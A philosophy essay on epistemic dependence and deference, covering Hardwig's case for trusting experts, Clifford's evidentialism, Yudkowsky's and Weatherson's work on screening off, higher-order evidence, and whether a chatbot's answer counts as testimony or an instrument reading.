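# Trusting evidence, trusting persons, and deferring to AI systems

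## Relying on evidence and relying on people

People generally come to believe a claim either by following the evidence for it or by taking the word of someone better placed to judge it. Social epistemology, the part of the theory of knowledge that studies how people rationally rely on one another, has a large literature on when and how far it is reasonable to take someone's word. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because people use them for many questions they used to ask doctors and lawyers or look up in reference books.

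A medical example shows the difference. Nora and Tom both feel their hearts skip, and a cardiologist correctly diagnoses both with premature ventricular contractions, early extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Nora, who once trained as a nurse, goes through her tracing with the cardiologist. She sees that some beats come early and are unusually wide, and she understands why that pattern points to the lower chambers. Tom sees only a wavy line in his tracing and believes the diagnosis because the cardiologist tells him so. They may be equally sure. But if the cardiologist turns out to be an impostor, Tom has no reason left for his belief, whereas Nora still has the tracing and what she knows about reading it.

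Nora relies on evidence, which *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) defines roughly as anything that counts toward establishing the truth of a claim, including sound arguments as well as facts. Tom relies on testimony, which is a statement that something is true, offered as a reason to believe it. He defers to the source, which means he forms a belief because the source holds or reports it, instead of working the question out himself. People can also defer in their credences, or degrees of belief, which philosophers express as probabilities between 0 and 1. Tom defers just as much if he moves his credence to 0.7 because the cardiologist calls the diagnosis 70% likely.

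### Expertise and authority

The cardiologist is an expert. She is also an epistemic authority for Tom, which means that she is much better placed than he is to judge the subject, so her verdict has special weight for him. Writers often use "expert" and "epistemic authority" interchangeably, but the terms mean different things.

Whether someone is an expert depends on how they compare with a whole community. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) quotes a definition by the epistemologist Alvin Goldman, on which an expert on a subject has more true beliefs about it than most people and fewer false ones, and has a very substantial number of true beliefs in absolute terms. Without the absolute requirement, someone who knew little could count as an expert merely because everyone around them knew even less. An earlier version of Goldman's definition also requires the ability to answer new questions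 in the field.

A person is an authority for particular people on a particular subject. *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities* (Croce 2017) gives the example of José Mourinho, who is an expert in football tactics wherever he is and whomever he is talking to. He is an authority on tactics for amateur coaches, but may not be one for his mentor Louis van Gaal, or for Carlo Ancelotti, who has won the Champions League more often. Authority without expertise is just as common. A student who has taken one undergraduate course on northern European literature can be an authority on Baltic writers for someone who has never heard of any.

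For one person to be an authority for another, the gap in reliability between them must be substantial. Jäger observes that if one person is right 80% of the time and another 78%, we would not normally call the first an authority for the second. The gap can also close. In a case Jäger takes from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, a doctor who used to give sensible advice loses her authority when she tells a patient to take 4,000 pills.

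Croce, developing a remark of Zagzebski's, adds that an authority in the full sense must have an ongoing relationship with the person who defers, so as to respond to that person's needs. This seems too strong for a general definition, since people defer to compilers of medical handbooks whom they will never meet. A more consequential dispute is over whether someone can be my authority just because I believe they are much better placed than I am. Some philosophers say yes, which makes a quack an authority for his devoted followers. Jäger prefers to require that the belief be true. His version is more useful for asking when deference is warranted, because it distinguishes authorities from people who are only believed to be authorities.

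### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig wrote against what he called epistemic individualism, the picture of a rational person as someone who holds the evidence for her own beliefs. His argument has these steps:

1. Nobody can gather the evidence for more than a fraction of what they believe.
2. A layman can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, even if he cannot follow the expert's reasons.
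3. A layman in that position has good reasons to believe the claim itself.
4. Within the expert's field, the expert's judgement is better than the layman's, so a rational layman will usually defer and not make up his own mind.
5. Researchers depend on one another in the same way, and much of what we count as knowledge rests on evidence that no single knower holds.
6. So rational belief, and much knowledge, requires trust in other people.

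The opening premise is hard to dispute. Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence, among them that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of the carburettor. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them, but not for all. He argues that a layman can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, because the layman has grounds to think the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry. Tom, for example, knows that cardiologists train for years and that this one looked at his tracing. Hardwig applies the point even to someone who could never do the inquiry or understand its results, and uses himself as an example. After a losing struggle with freshman calculus, he doubts that he could ever possess the evidence for his belief in relativity.

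Hardwig's argument depends mainly on the step from "the expert has good reasons" to "I have good reasons". He defends this step by arguing that, without it, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be. This is a strong argument against a blanket ban on deference, but it does not show that any given act of deference is warranted. A stubborn individualist can still reply that people should believe much less than they do.

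A more moderate individualist will suggest that Tom should at least read up on hearts and check what he hears. Hardwig thinks this makes things worse, because a few evenings of reading give Tom a cruder opinion than the one he already has from the cardiologist. If he asks other doctors about her, he is relying on those doctors, and only someone with her training can judge any objection he raises. Hardwig allows that a layman may rationally refuse to defer if he has grounds to think that the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues, and says that where experts disagree, he should suspend judgement if he can. The argument is weakest on how a layman finds experts in the first place. Hardwig claims that even a layman who chooses a lesser expert does better than he would alone, but this is plausible only if the person he chooses is an expert of some kind. Hardwig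 concedes that picking out the best experts is often an "excruciating" practical problem, and Jäger notes that believers in conspiracy theories typically go wrong here by deferring to charlatans.

The claim about researchers rests on a short physics paper with 99 authors, reporting measurements of charmed particles, which are short-lived subatomic particles. William Bugg, one of the 99, described the work to Hardwig. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years. Roughly 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places went through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated 47 that involved charmed particles. Many of the 99 would not know how a given number in the paper came about. None of them could have made the theoretical revisions that gave the experiment much of its point,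 most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the apparatus.

The physics collaboration goes further than Tom's case, because no one in it has seen all the evidence and can assess it. Tom's cardiologist has at least seen the tracing and can read it, and with enough talent and time Tom might have been able to do the same. Hardwig gives a simplified example with five people. A knows that *m*, and B knows that *n*. C learns *m* from A and knows that *m* implies *o*. D learns *n* from B and *o* from C, and knows that together they imply *p*. E learns *p* from D. Hardwig asks whether anyone knows *p* if this is the only way to reach it. He sees two acceptable answers and leaves the choice to the reader. Either D and E know *p* "vicariously", without possessing the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community of five knows *p* and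 no individual does.

Whichever answer is right, people depend on one another, but "trust in persons" may be too narrow a name for what the group relies on. D needs good reason to think that B's work is sound. That reason comes partly from B's honesty and competence and partly from other people's checks on B. Bugg's own account includes a meeting at which the team argued over the draft and the methods of analysis.

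### The ideal of judging for oneself

The outlook that Hardwig attacks has a long history. Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that what an expert knows can be no more than opinion in a person who takes it on trust. He wrote that we may as rationally hope to see with other men's eyes as to know by their understandings. Other people's opinions make us "not one jot the more knowing", even when they happen to be true. Aristotle knew a great deal, but repeating his views does not make anyone knowledgeable. Locke compared borrowed opinions to fairy money, which is gold in the giver's hand but turns to leaves and dust when the receiver tries to use it.

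In *The Ethics of Belief*, the Victorian mathematician Clifford turned the ideal into a moral rule: "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." His shipowner talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford holds him guilty whether or not it sinks, because the evidence before him gave him no right to believe the ship was safe. Clifford tells the busy man who says he has no time to study difficult questions that he should then have no time to believe. Oliveira, in the entry *Clifford, William Kingdon*, calls this a moralised form of evidentialism. Feldman and Conee's *Evidentialism* (1985) states the doctrine as a non-moral view about what makes a belief justified.

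In the part of his essay headed "The Weight of Authority", Clifford is much more accommodating about testimony than he is towards the busy man. His rule would otherwise look unworkable for Hardwig's list, since almost nobody has time to study lung cancer, carburettors and relativity. Clifford says we may believe what a person tells us if we have reasonable grounds for trusting his veracity, his knowledge (he has had the opportunity to find out) and his judgement (he has made proper use of it). A chemist who says that certain substances combine to make another meets these conditions, even if his listener never sees the experiment. So does an Arctic explorer who reports the depth of the sea where he has been. An old whaler who says that the ice is 300 feet thick all the way to the Pole does not, however honest he is, because he had no means of finding out.

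Clifford and Hardwig agree that a layman may defer, and that a chain of people taking each other's word has to end with someone who has examined the evidence. They disagree about the people in between. Clifford says that a person who passes on a claim without testing it is "out of court" and that his word is worth nothing. Read strictly, this rule excludes E's belief in *p* and most of what physicists believe about one another's results. A looser reading, which requires only that somebody competent has tested each component, fits the case of the 99 authors well enough and keeps what is valuable in the rule.

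Locke's point also still holds, since Tom cannot say what would count against his diagnosis and could not apply it to another patient's tracing. Hardwig shows that nobody can have Nora's kind of grasp of more than a few subjects, and that for the rest a layman can usually do no better than ask Clifford's questions about the informant.

### An expert's word as evidence

Tom may seem to have replaced evidence with trust, and Hardwig describes such cases in nearly those terms. He says a layman's reasons for believing an expert are good reasons of an odd kind, because they are not evidence for the claim. On this view, Tom has evidence only that the cardiologist knows what she is talking about. Hearing her diagnosis doesn't strengthen the case for it, because the tracing hasn't changed. If a rival cardiologist produces contrary evidence, Tom's confidence in his doctor doesn't count against it,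 though the tracing does. Tom could also have excellent reasons to believe an expert on a matter where there is no evidence.

These arguments work for one sense of the word, in which evidence is the case that inquirers have assembled for a claim. In another sense, a person's evidence is whatever ought to change that person's credence, and the cardiologist's word plainly qualifies. Suppose Tom begins with a credence of 0.3 that he has the condition, and suppose that the cardiologist gives this diagnosis to 95% of the patients who have it and to 5% of those who do not. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of new information, then gives

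P(condition, given her diagnosis) = (0.95 × 0.3) / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) ≈ 0.89.

The figures are made up, but the principle is general. A source's word is evidence for a claim whenever the source is more likely to affirm the claim if it is true than if it is false. A thermometer reading is evidence for the same reason. Hardwig's expert on a matter without evidence then gives misleading evidence, like a planted fingerprint. Jäger reports that some philosophers think that in testimony between people, the speaker also vouches for the claim and takes on the job of answering challenges to it. That may be so, but a person's word can still be good evidence for a claim when the person also vouches for it.

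Hardwig says that most of his paper stands if one grants only that the layman's reasons depend on the expert's, and this dependence is the real difficulty. For example, if three colleagues repeat the cardiologist's verdict without looking at the tracing, Tom gains almost nothing from hearing them. If Nora has all the evidence the cardiologist had and reads it equally well, the cardiologist's opinion may add nothing to the tracing (the tracing then "screens off" the opinion). If she is unsure of her reading, the opinion is a useful check on it. Another question is whether Tom's own hunches should still count once he has the verdict, or whether the verdict replaces them, as defenders of "preemption" hold.

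A human specialist normally reaches the verdict and the reasons through the same inquiry, and a patient can ask for both. Clifford trusted his chemist partly because scientific training encourages honesty and caution, and because other chemists test the results. Jäger notes that people also ascribe authority to instruments and theories, but he considers the authority of persons more fundamental because persons produce the instruments and theories. AI systems fit this pattern awkwardly. A program that classifies heart tracings may give a diagnosis and a probability without reasons, which leaves its users in roughly Tom's position. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, may give the same diagnosis with an argument that Nora can check step by step against the tracing, and the argument's source then hardly matters to her.

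But a system can also produce a plausible argument that played no part in how it reached its answer. If the argument is good, it still gives Nora a reason to believe the conclusion. However, she cannot treat it as a record of how the system works, or infer from it that the system's next diagnosis, on a tracing she cannot read, will be as well reasoned.

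## When the evidence makes its source irrelevant

When Nora can check an argument for herself, the argument screens off its source. One fact screens off another when, once you know the first, learning the second no longer changes the probability of the claim. The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach introduced the idea in *The Direction of Time*, as part of a method for inferring that two events have a common cause. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, gives his definition as two conditions. C screens off B from A when:

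1. P(A | B) > P(A). Taken alone, B makes A more probable.
2. P(A | B and C) = P(A | C). Once you know C, B makes no further difference.

Weatherson gives the example of a detective who finds a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene. The prints are evidence of guilt because they show that the suspect was there. If the detective already knows that the suspect was there when the crime happened, whether the prints are there makes no difference to the case. Weatherson also gives an example from polls on the 2008 American presidential election. Massachusetts voters were much more likely than Alabama voters to have chosen Barack Obama. But pro-choice voters in the two states backed him at roughly the same rate, so once you know that a voter is pro-choice, knowing their state adds almost nothing to your ability to predict their vote.

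### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, applied the idea to experts in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. In his example, Arthur hears two surprising claims about rocks. He gives 90% credence to the one from Barry, a famous geologist, and 10% to the one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent who has occasional psychotic episodes. Arthur then hears two surprising claims about physics from David and Ernie, whose credentials he doesn't know. David supports his claim with detailed arguments and references, and Ernie supports his with several leaps of faith. Each says this is the best explanation he could give anyone. Arthur gives David's claim 90% credence and Ernie's 10%.

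Authority and argument seem to work the same way so far, but a difference appears when Arthur learns more. Suppose Barry and Charles both produce full, equally good technical cases with references that check out, and David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials (both may be physicists, or both clowns). If Arthur can follow the technical material, Barry now has at most a small advantage over Charles, but David keeps nearly all of his advantage over Ernie. A listener who knows the speaker's authority still has reason to ask for the argument, but once he fully knows the argument, he has little left to learn from the speaker's authority.

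Yudkowsky argues that probability theory can treat authority and argument alike, using the example of a sprinkler. When the sprinkler is running, the pavement has a 90% chance of being slippery. The sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, so if you learn only that it is night, the chance is 9%. If you also learn that the sprinkler is running, the chance is 90%, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. To work this out, you need to know how the facts depend on one another as well as the two probabilities.

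Experts, Yudkowsky argues, stand at the end of a similar chain:

truth → quality of the arguments → expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts tend to believe what the good arguments support. A layman who learns only what an expert believes can infer that good arguments probably exist, and from this that the claim is probably true. If he already knows how good the arguments are, the expert's belief has nothing to add:

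P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

### A worked example

Suppose that half of the patients sent for a certain scan have the disease it looks for. A particular sign appears on 90% of the scans of ill patients and on 10% of the scans of healthy ones. A specialist reads the sign correctly 95% of the time, whether it is there or not, and her mistakes have nothing to do with whether the patient is ill. She reports that the sign is present. The probability of this report is

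- for an ill patient: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86
- for a healthy patient: 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14

Since the two groups are equally large, someone who hears only her report should think it 86% likely that the patient is ill.

Someone who sees the sign for certain should think it 90% likely, because 90 of every 100 scans that show it come from ill patients. If he then hears the specialist's "present", he has to multiply the figures for the ill and the healthy by the same 0.95, which cancels out:

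(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.90

Even if she says "absent", he should stay at 90%, since he knows she has made one of her rare mistakes. Her reliability matters only to people who haven't seen the sign. If she read scans correctly just 60% of the time, a layman who heard her say "present" would be at 58%, but the man who has seen the sign would still be at 90%.

The 95% figure combines the specialist's skill and her honesty. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) models expertise and trustworthiness separately, in a network of probabilities much like Yudkowsky's chain. In two experiments, people rated how convincing a claim was when an expert backed it, and their ratings broadly matched the model.

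### What the result depends on

The hearer must be able to assess the argument. The 90% applies to someone who is certain that the sign is there. A layman who holds the scan but sees only grey patches doesn't have the evidence in the relevant sense, so the specialist's word is worth as much to him as before. Similarly, someone who reads a language model's long legal argument and can't tell a good step from a bad one has to rely on what he knows about the model's record. People can also overrate how well they follow a technical argument, and then they will disregard the source too early.

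The argument must also contain everything the expert relied on. Yudkowsky includes this condition by having Ernie say he has made the best case he can. Readers of the essay pointed out that his diagram uses one label for both the reasons that convinced the expert and the reasons she passes on. These are rarely the same, because few experts write out all their reasons for an audience that can follow them, and what they do write is often a small part of what persuaded them. The reasons they leave out still give their opinion some weight.

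Finally, the source is irrelevant only if nobody chose the argument because it is convincing. If a clinic scans a patient ten times and shows only the one image that has the sign, that image is much weaker evidence than the 90% figure suggests.

Yudkowsky accepts that reliance on authority never disappears completely. A good authority is more likely to know of any opposing evidence, and hearing the evidence a lesser authority considered can't make up for what she missed. Judging a step in an argument may also take intuitions that come only with thirty years of experience. He therefore thinks it right to give slightly more credence to a statement about Bayesian probability from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on the subject, than to the same statement from himself. He adds that a stronger argument easily outweighs this advantage, and that he once found a small error in one of Jaynes's books.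 These concessions imply that the truth can affect an expert's belief by routes other than the argument presented, so the equation, which is exact for the diagram, is only approximate for most real experts.

One reader objected that by swapping a few words one could argue just as plausibly that authority screens off argument. In the scan example, knowing about the sign makes the specialist's verdict irrelevant, but the reverse is false. Someone who has heard the specialist say "present" is at 86%. If he then learns for certain that the sign is there, he should go up to 90%, and if he learns that it is not there, he should drop to 10%.

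The objection has a point, because the result depends on which fact is in the middle of the chain. Suppose a company's scientist settles a question in the laboratory, and a press officer who knows only her conclusion writes a persuasive article defending it. A reader who can judge only how well the article reads learns something from the scientist's conclusion, but nothing more from the article.

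### Whether a judgment replaces its own evidence

A more serious version of the reversal concerns a person's own judgments. Suppose the specialist looks at the scan, sees the sign and judges that it is present. A colleague who hears only her judgment should be 86% confident. It is less clear how confident she should be herself. She has seen the sign, and she also knows that a reliable reader, herself, has judged it to be there. If she counted these as two independent pieces of evidence, she would be about 98% confident, which is too high because she based her judgment only on the sign.

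Weatherson describes two ways to avoid this double counting. According to the thesis "judgments screen evidence", once she has made her judgment, the evidence behind it adds no support beyond the fact that she made it. She should then be 86% confident, like her colleague. According to the rival thesis, "evidence screens judgments", her judgment adds no support beyond what the sign already provides, and she should be 90% confident.

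"Judgments screen evidence" is attractive because it reconciles three plausible ideas. Other people can treat a person's judgment as evidence, so it would be odd if she could not. She must not count the same thing twice. And it would be wrong for her simply to ignore her evidence. On this thesis she doesn't ignore it, just as the detective doesn't ignore the fingerprints once he knows that the suspect was there. But as Weatherson points out, "evidence screens judgments" reconciles the same three ideas, so the worry about double counting is no reason to prefer one thesis to the other.

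Philosophers care about the thesis partly because it supports a popular view of disagreement. On the Equal Weight View, a person who finds that a peer disagrees should give the peer's opinion as much weight as her own. A peer is someone who has the same evidence and is equally good at judging it. In Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, as they have done for years. When their answers have differed, they have been right equally often. In Weatherson's figures, the bill is $70 and they add a 20% tip, so each owes $42. One friend gets $42 and the other $45. Christensen thinks the one who got $42 should now be about equally confident in the two answers.

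Weatherson argues that this is right only if judgments screen evidence. The friend who did the sum correctly knows that she got $42 and that her companion got $45, and these two facts may cancel out. But she also has the sum itself, which still supports $42 and breaks the tie. She could reason that, since the answer is $42, her companion must have made a mistake this time. Adam Elga, who defends the Equal Weight View, rules out this reasoning by requiring her to use the probability she would have given to being right before she thought about the bill. Weatherson thinks the best justification for this rule would be that the sum no longer counts as evidence once she has made a judgment from it.

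Weatherson finds the same assumption in Roger White's argument that a body of evidence can never make both a belief and its opposite rational. White suggests that if it could, weighing the evidence would be no better a guide to the truth than taking a pill that produces a belief at random. Weatherson replies that, unlike the person who takes the pill, the person who weighs the evidence has it. The comparison works only if forming a judgment somehow removes that difference.

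In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects to the Equal Weight View on similar grounds. If one person has a credence of 0.8 and a peer has 0.2, both are supposed to move to 0.5, whatever their shared evidence supports. That evidence determined what was reasonable before they learned of the disagreement, but now it makes no difference. In another of his cases, the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but two peers misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. On the Equal Weight View, the reasonable credence for both is now the average, 0.8, although neither had a good reason for anything like it. Kelly then applies the principle to a single thinker who doesn't yet know what anyone else believes. If opinions replace evidence there too, she ought to have whatever credence she happens to have formed.

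### Weatherson's case against the thesis

One of Weatherson's counterexamples bears directly on deference. It builds on Andy Egan and Elga's case of a man whose sense of direction is so poor that he usually picks the wrong road, even when he tries to correct for this. Egan and Elga say that he should suspend judgment at every junction. Weatherson adds nine experts, who have consulted one another and all say that the road goes left. The man hears them and judges that it goes left. His agreement is a small reason to doubt the answer, but the experts' testimony surely outweighs it. If judgments screen evidence, however, that testimony stops counting as evidence once he makes his judgment, leaving him with only the verdict of someone who is usually wrong. It is hard to believe that accepting the experts' testimony would have this effect.

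Weatherson considers the regress objection fatal. Suppose a judgment J replaces the evidence E. The thinker can now ask what to believe given J, and her answer is a new judgment, J′. By the same reasoning, J′ should replace J, a further judgment should replace J′, and so on. In the end, every piece of evidence she has is screened off by something else.

A defender could say that the regress is harmless because a rational person makes only judgments that she would still endorse after taking into account that she had made them. Weatherson answers with a baseball fan who knows that he is slightly overconfident. When his credence in a result is x, the rational credence is

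y = x + sin(2πx)/50

If he starts at 0.75, he should move to 0.73. If he then treats 0.73 as a fresh judgment and corrects it the same way, he gets 0.71, and further corrections move him towards 0.5. The correction leaves only credences of 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged. Yet when a strong team plays a weak one, the right credence that the strong team will win is obviously high but less than 1.

Alternatively, a defender could stop the regress after one step, so that J replaces E but nothing replaces J. Weatherson sees no good reason to stop there. He imagines a woman who knows that a basket holds two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. She has made mistakes with simple sums before, but she also greatly overestimates how often she makes them. If she must correct for her mistakes, it is unclear why she should not also correct for her excessive self-doubt. The natural place to stop is the evidence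 itself, which entails that the basket holds four pieces of fruit.

Weatherson's medical counterexample is less convincing. Helen has been on duty for twelve hours, and doctors who have worked that long tend to be too cautious. She is immune to this but has no reason to think so. She judges that a patient probably needs 100 micrograms of a drug, but the drug would harm him if his symptoms had certain other realistic causes, which further tests could rule out. If only her judgment counted, she should reason that doctors in her state are usually too cautious, and prescribe without the tests. Weatherson calls that a horrible breach of good practice. But a defender can say that Helen should become somewhat more confident and still order the tests, because a harmful dose is so much worse than a delay. So we can't safely infer what she should believe from what she should do.

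### Evidence about one's own reasoning

People who have the evidence may still need to consider what others think of it. Kelly himself describes a mathematician who proves a long-standing conjecture and correctly recognises that her proof is sound. She shows it to her colleagues one at a time, making sure that they don't influence each other, and they all tell her it is unsound. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain that the proof is sound. If the proof screened off the opinions of other mathematicians, as Yudkowsky's equation suggests, their verdicts should not affect her confidence at all.

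They affect her because they are higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Higher-Order Evidence* defines this as evidence about a believer's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation. Christensen illustrates it with a logic puzzle. A volunteer is told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong while feeling perfectly clear-headed. Christensen thinks the volunteer's confidence should fall sharply, even if he is one of the 20% who are immune.

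Weatherson argues that this verdict also needs the thesis that judgments screen evidence. The premises about bulls still entail the answer, and the volunteer still has them, so it is hard to see how a fact about coffee could weaken his case unless his case consisted only of his own judgment. Christensen's account gives defenders of higher-order evidence a way to resist this argument. He agrees that the premises support the answer as strongly as ever, but he thinks the volunteer has to "bracket" them, at least to some extent, because the volunteer can't trust himself to see what they support. Otherwise the volunteer could argue that his answer is correct, that the drug would probably have led him to a wrong one, and that he must therefore be immune. Drugged volunteers who got the puzzle wrong could argue the same thing with the same conviction.

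Bracketing is a much weaker requirement than letting every judgment replace its evidence. It applies only when a thinker has reason to doubt her reasoning, and it can be partial. It also depends on who is thinking. A friend who knows about the drug but has had no coffee can give the premises their full weight. Christensen uses the same idea to explain why a thinker's own belief gives her no extra evidence. If Alice and Ben have the same evidence and Alice reaches a conclusion, her belief can give Ben reason to think he may have misread the evidence, but Alice can't use it to check her own reasoning. This avoids double counting without the thesis that Weatherson attacks.

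The account leaves open how far the volunteer's confidence should fall. Christensen has met people who say it should be no higher than 20%, and others who say it should not fall at all. He also admits that by respecting the evidence about himself, the volunteer falls short of an ideal of logic, because he ends up doubting something his evidence entails. In *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic*, Knoks gives up the assumption that requirements of rationality are strict in order to develop this idea that ideals can conflict. Schwarz is inclined to accept the loss of confidence for ordinary thinkers but denies that an ideally rational thinker would lose any, since a logical truth follows from any evidence.

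Weatherson's own solution is that a doctor who has worked out the right dose and then learns that he has been awake for 36 hours should go on believing that the dose is right, though perhaps he should not believe that he ought to believe it. He should still have someone check the prescription, because a doctor's duty of care requires more than a correct belief.

This solution runs into difficulty when the situation repeats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a pilot, Aisha, who correctly calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is at an altitude where lack of oxygen impairs reasoning and pilots get such calculations right only half the time. If she may keep her belief about the fuel, she may do the same on every later flight. Sophie Horowitz points out that Aisha could then count each of her conclusions as a success and infer from her perfect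 record that the altitude never affected her. The absurdity of that inference is a good reason to side with Christensen about pilots and tired doctors, even if Weatherson is right that judgments generally do not replace the evidence behind them.

The 90% in the scan example therefore applies to a reader who has no reason to doubt that she saw the sign. If the specialist learns that she has been awake for 36 hours, she should be less confident until she has looked again or asked a rested colleague. The sign is still as strongly linked to the disease, so a rested colleague who sees it can stay at 90%. Someone who checks an argument himself depends less on its author, but he then depends on his own ability to check it, and other people's opinions can be evidence about that ability.

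## What kind of source an AI system is

Someone who can't check an argument has to rely on what he knows about its source, so it matters what kind of source it is. Suppose Tom, who has extra heartbeats, catches a cold and asks a chatbot whether people with his condition can take pseudoephedrine, a common decongestant. It answers that he should avoid the drug because it stimulates the heart and can make extra beats more frequent. Tom can't assess this explanation. If his cardiologist had told him the same thing and he accepted it, he would be believing her. It is less clear that he can believe a chatbot in this sense. Perhaps he can only treat its answer as a sign of what is true, like a thermometer reading.

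### Believing a speaker

Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *What Is It to Believe Someone?* (1979) that you can believe a statement because a person made it and still not believe the person. Suppose you are sure that a man wants to deceive you and will say the opposite of what he thinks, and you are also sure that he has the facts backwards. You can then work out that whatever he tells you will be true. You believe his statement because he made it, but you don't believe *him*, because in Anscombe's sense that would mean trusting him for the truth.

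In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig draws a related distinction between an informant and a source of information. Tree rings are a source of information about the age of a tree. People can be sources of information too, as when a colleague walks in with a dripping coat and you conclude that it is raining. An informant tells you things, and she can also work out why you are asking and mention something you hadn't thought to ask about. A good pharmacist would respond to Tom's question by finding out what other medicines he takes.

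Richard Moran built a theory of testimony around this difference in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), developing an idea of the philosopher Angus Ross. According to his "assurance view", a speaker who tells you something gives you a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence, because she freely takes responsibility for its truth. Moran draws on Paul Grice's work on meaning, which compares showing a man a photograph of his wife being too familiar with someone else to showing him a drawing of the same scene. The husband would learn of the scene from the photograph even if he found it lying on the floor, but the drawing gives him a reason to believe the scene happened only if he recognises that whoever drew it means to tell him so.

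Evidence usually loses its force when we learn that somebody produced it to convince us, as a planted footprint does. A speaker's words keep their force even though she openly intends to convince us, but they lose it if we learn that she wasn't telling us anything and was, say, practising her pronunciation. The assurance view also explains why hearers can pass challenges on. If a friend disputes what Tom believes about his heart, Tom can refer the friend to the cardiologist, who took responsibility for defending the diagnosis when she gave it.

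Moran accepts that an assurance is a good reason for belief only under further conditions, such as the speaker's honesty and knowledge. Critics reply that these conditions then provide the whole reason for belief. On the evidential view, a speaker's assurance supports a belief only so far as it indicates that the belief is true. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of an eavesdropper, whom nobody has assured of anything. If he knows as much about the speaker as her intended hearer does, he seems to have an equally good reason to believe what she says. Putriningrum, in *The Importance of Sincerity*, criticizes a narrower part of the theory. Moran relies on sincerity to connect a speaker's words with what she will stand behind, but hearers have no guarantee of sincerity, so Putriningrum concludes that assurance alone gives only weak support.

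The evidential view can still explain why vouching for a claim matters. A speaker who vouches for a claim risks her reputation, and people tend to be more careful when they have something to lose. Suppose a doctor's casual remarks are right 80% of the time and her signed reports 95% of the time. Her signature then gives a patient more reason to believe her. If her signed reports were no more accurate than her remarks, her signature would give the patient no further reason to believe the diagnosis, although the patient would still know whom to blame if it were wrong.

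I think the evidential view explains why a hearer should believe a speaker, and the assurance view explains what the speaker owes him. A chatbot that can't take responsibility may still give Tom good reason to avoid the decongestant. But it lacks one of the usual motives for being careful, so he needs another reason to think it's accurate.

### Four ways to classify the chatbot's answer

Ernest Sosa's *Knowledge: Instrumental and Testimonial* (2006) gives some support to the idea that a chatbot's answer is an instrument reading. Sosa points out that instruments, like speakers, deliver propositions. A thermometer, for example, delivers the proposition that Tom's temperature is 38 degrees. We can rely on an instrument if it would not easily deliver a false proposition of the relevant kind. Sosa doesn't think we can explain this reliance as trust in testimony, because hearers already use language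 as a kind of instrument for finding out what speakers think.

Sosa's condition is easy to apply to a thermometer, which measures one quantity and has a known margin of error. A chatbot answers questions about drugs, tax law and Baltic writers, and it may be excellent on one subject and poor on another. When asked about drugs, it may do better with common medicines than with rare ones, or change its answer when Tom rewords his question. So Tom would need to know how accurate it is on questions like his, which he can't learn from its general reputation for accuracy. The comparison with a thermometer also leaves out the explanation that came with the chatbot's answer, which someone with Nora's training could check.

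The chatbot's answer has the form of testimony, since it states that something is so and offers a reason. The chatbot may also behave like Craig's informant and ask Tom about his other medicines. On the assurance view, however, somebody has to take responsibility for the claim. A chatbot can produce the words "I assure you", but nobody can sue it or take away its licence. If Tom challenges the answer, the chatbot may defend it or may apologise and give the opposite answer, and neither response looks much like standing by a claim.

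The company behind a chatbot could vouch for its answers instead. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on false information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and held the airline liable. An airline can reasonably answer for what its website tells customers about its own fares. Companies that offer general-purpose chatbots, however, usually warn users that answers may contain mistakes, which comes close to declining to vouch for any particular answer.

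Perhaps, then, Tom is really relying on the people whose writing went into the system. Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans take a similar view in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025). They find it more helpful to compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information others have gathered, than with intelligent agents. On their view, the chatbot gives Tom access to what doctors and pharmacologists have written, much as a library would.

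A library record has an author, and Tom can ask Clifford's questions about the author's veracity, knowledge and judgement. The chatbot's answer, however, may draw on a drug label, a textbook and a forum post without matching any of them. Anscombe discusses interpreters, who translate claims without having to believe them. A listener relies on the interpreter for the translation and on the original speaker for the truth, but the chatbot's answer may have no original speaker. It can also be false even if everything in its sources is true. For example, a system might combine "this drug is safe for most adults" and "extra beats are usually harmless" into "this drug is safe for people with extra beats".

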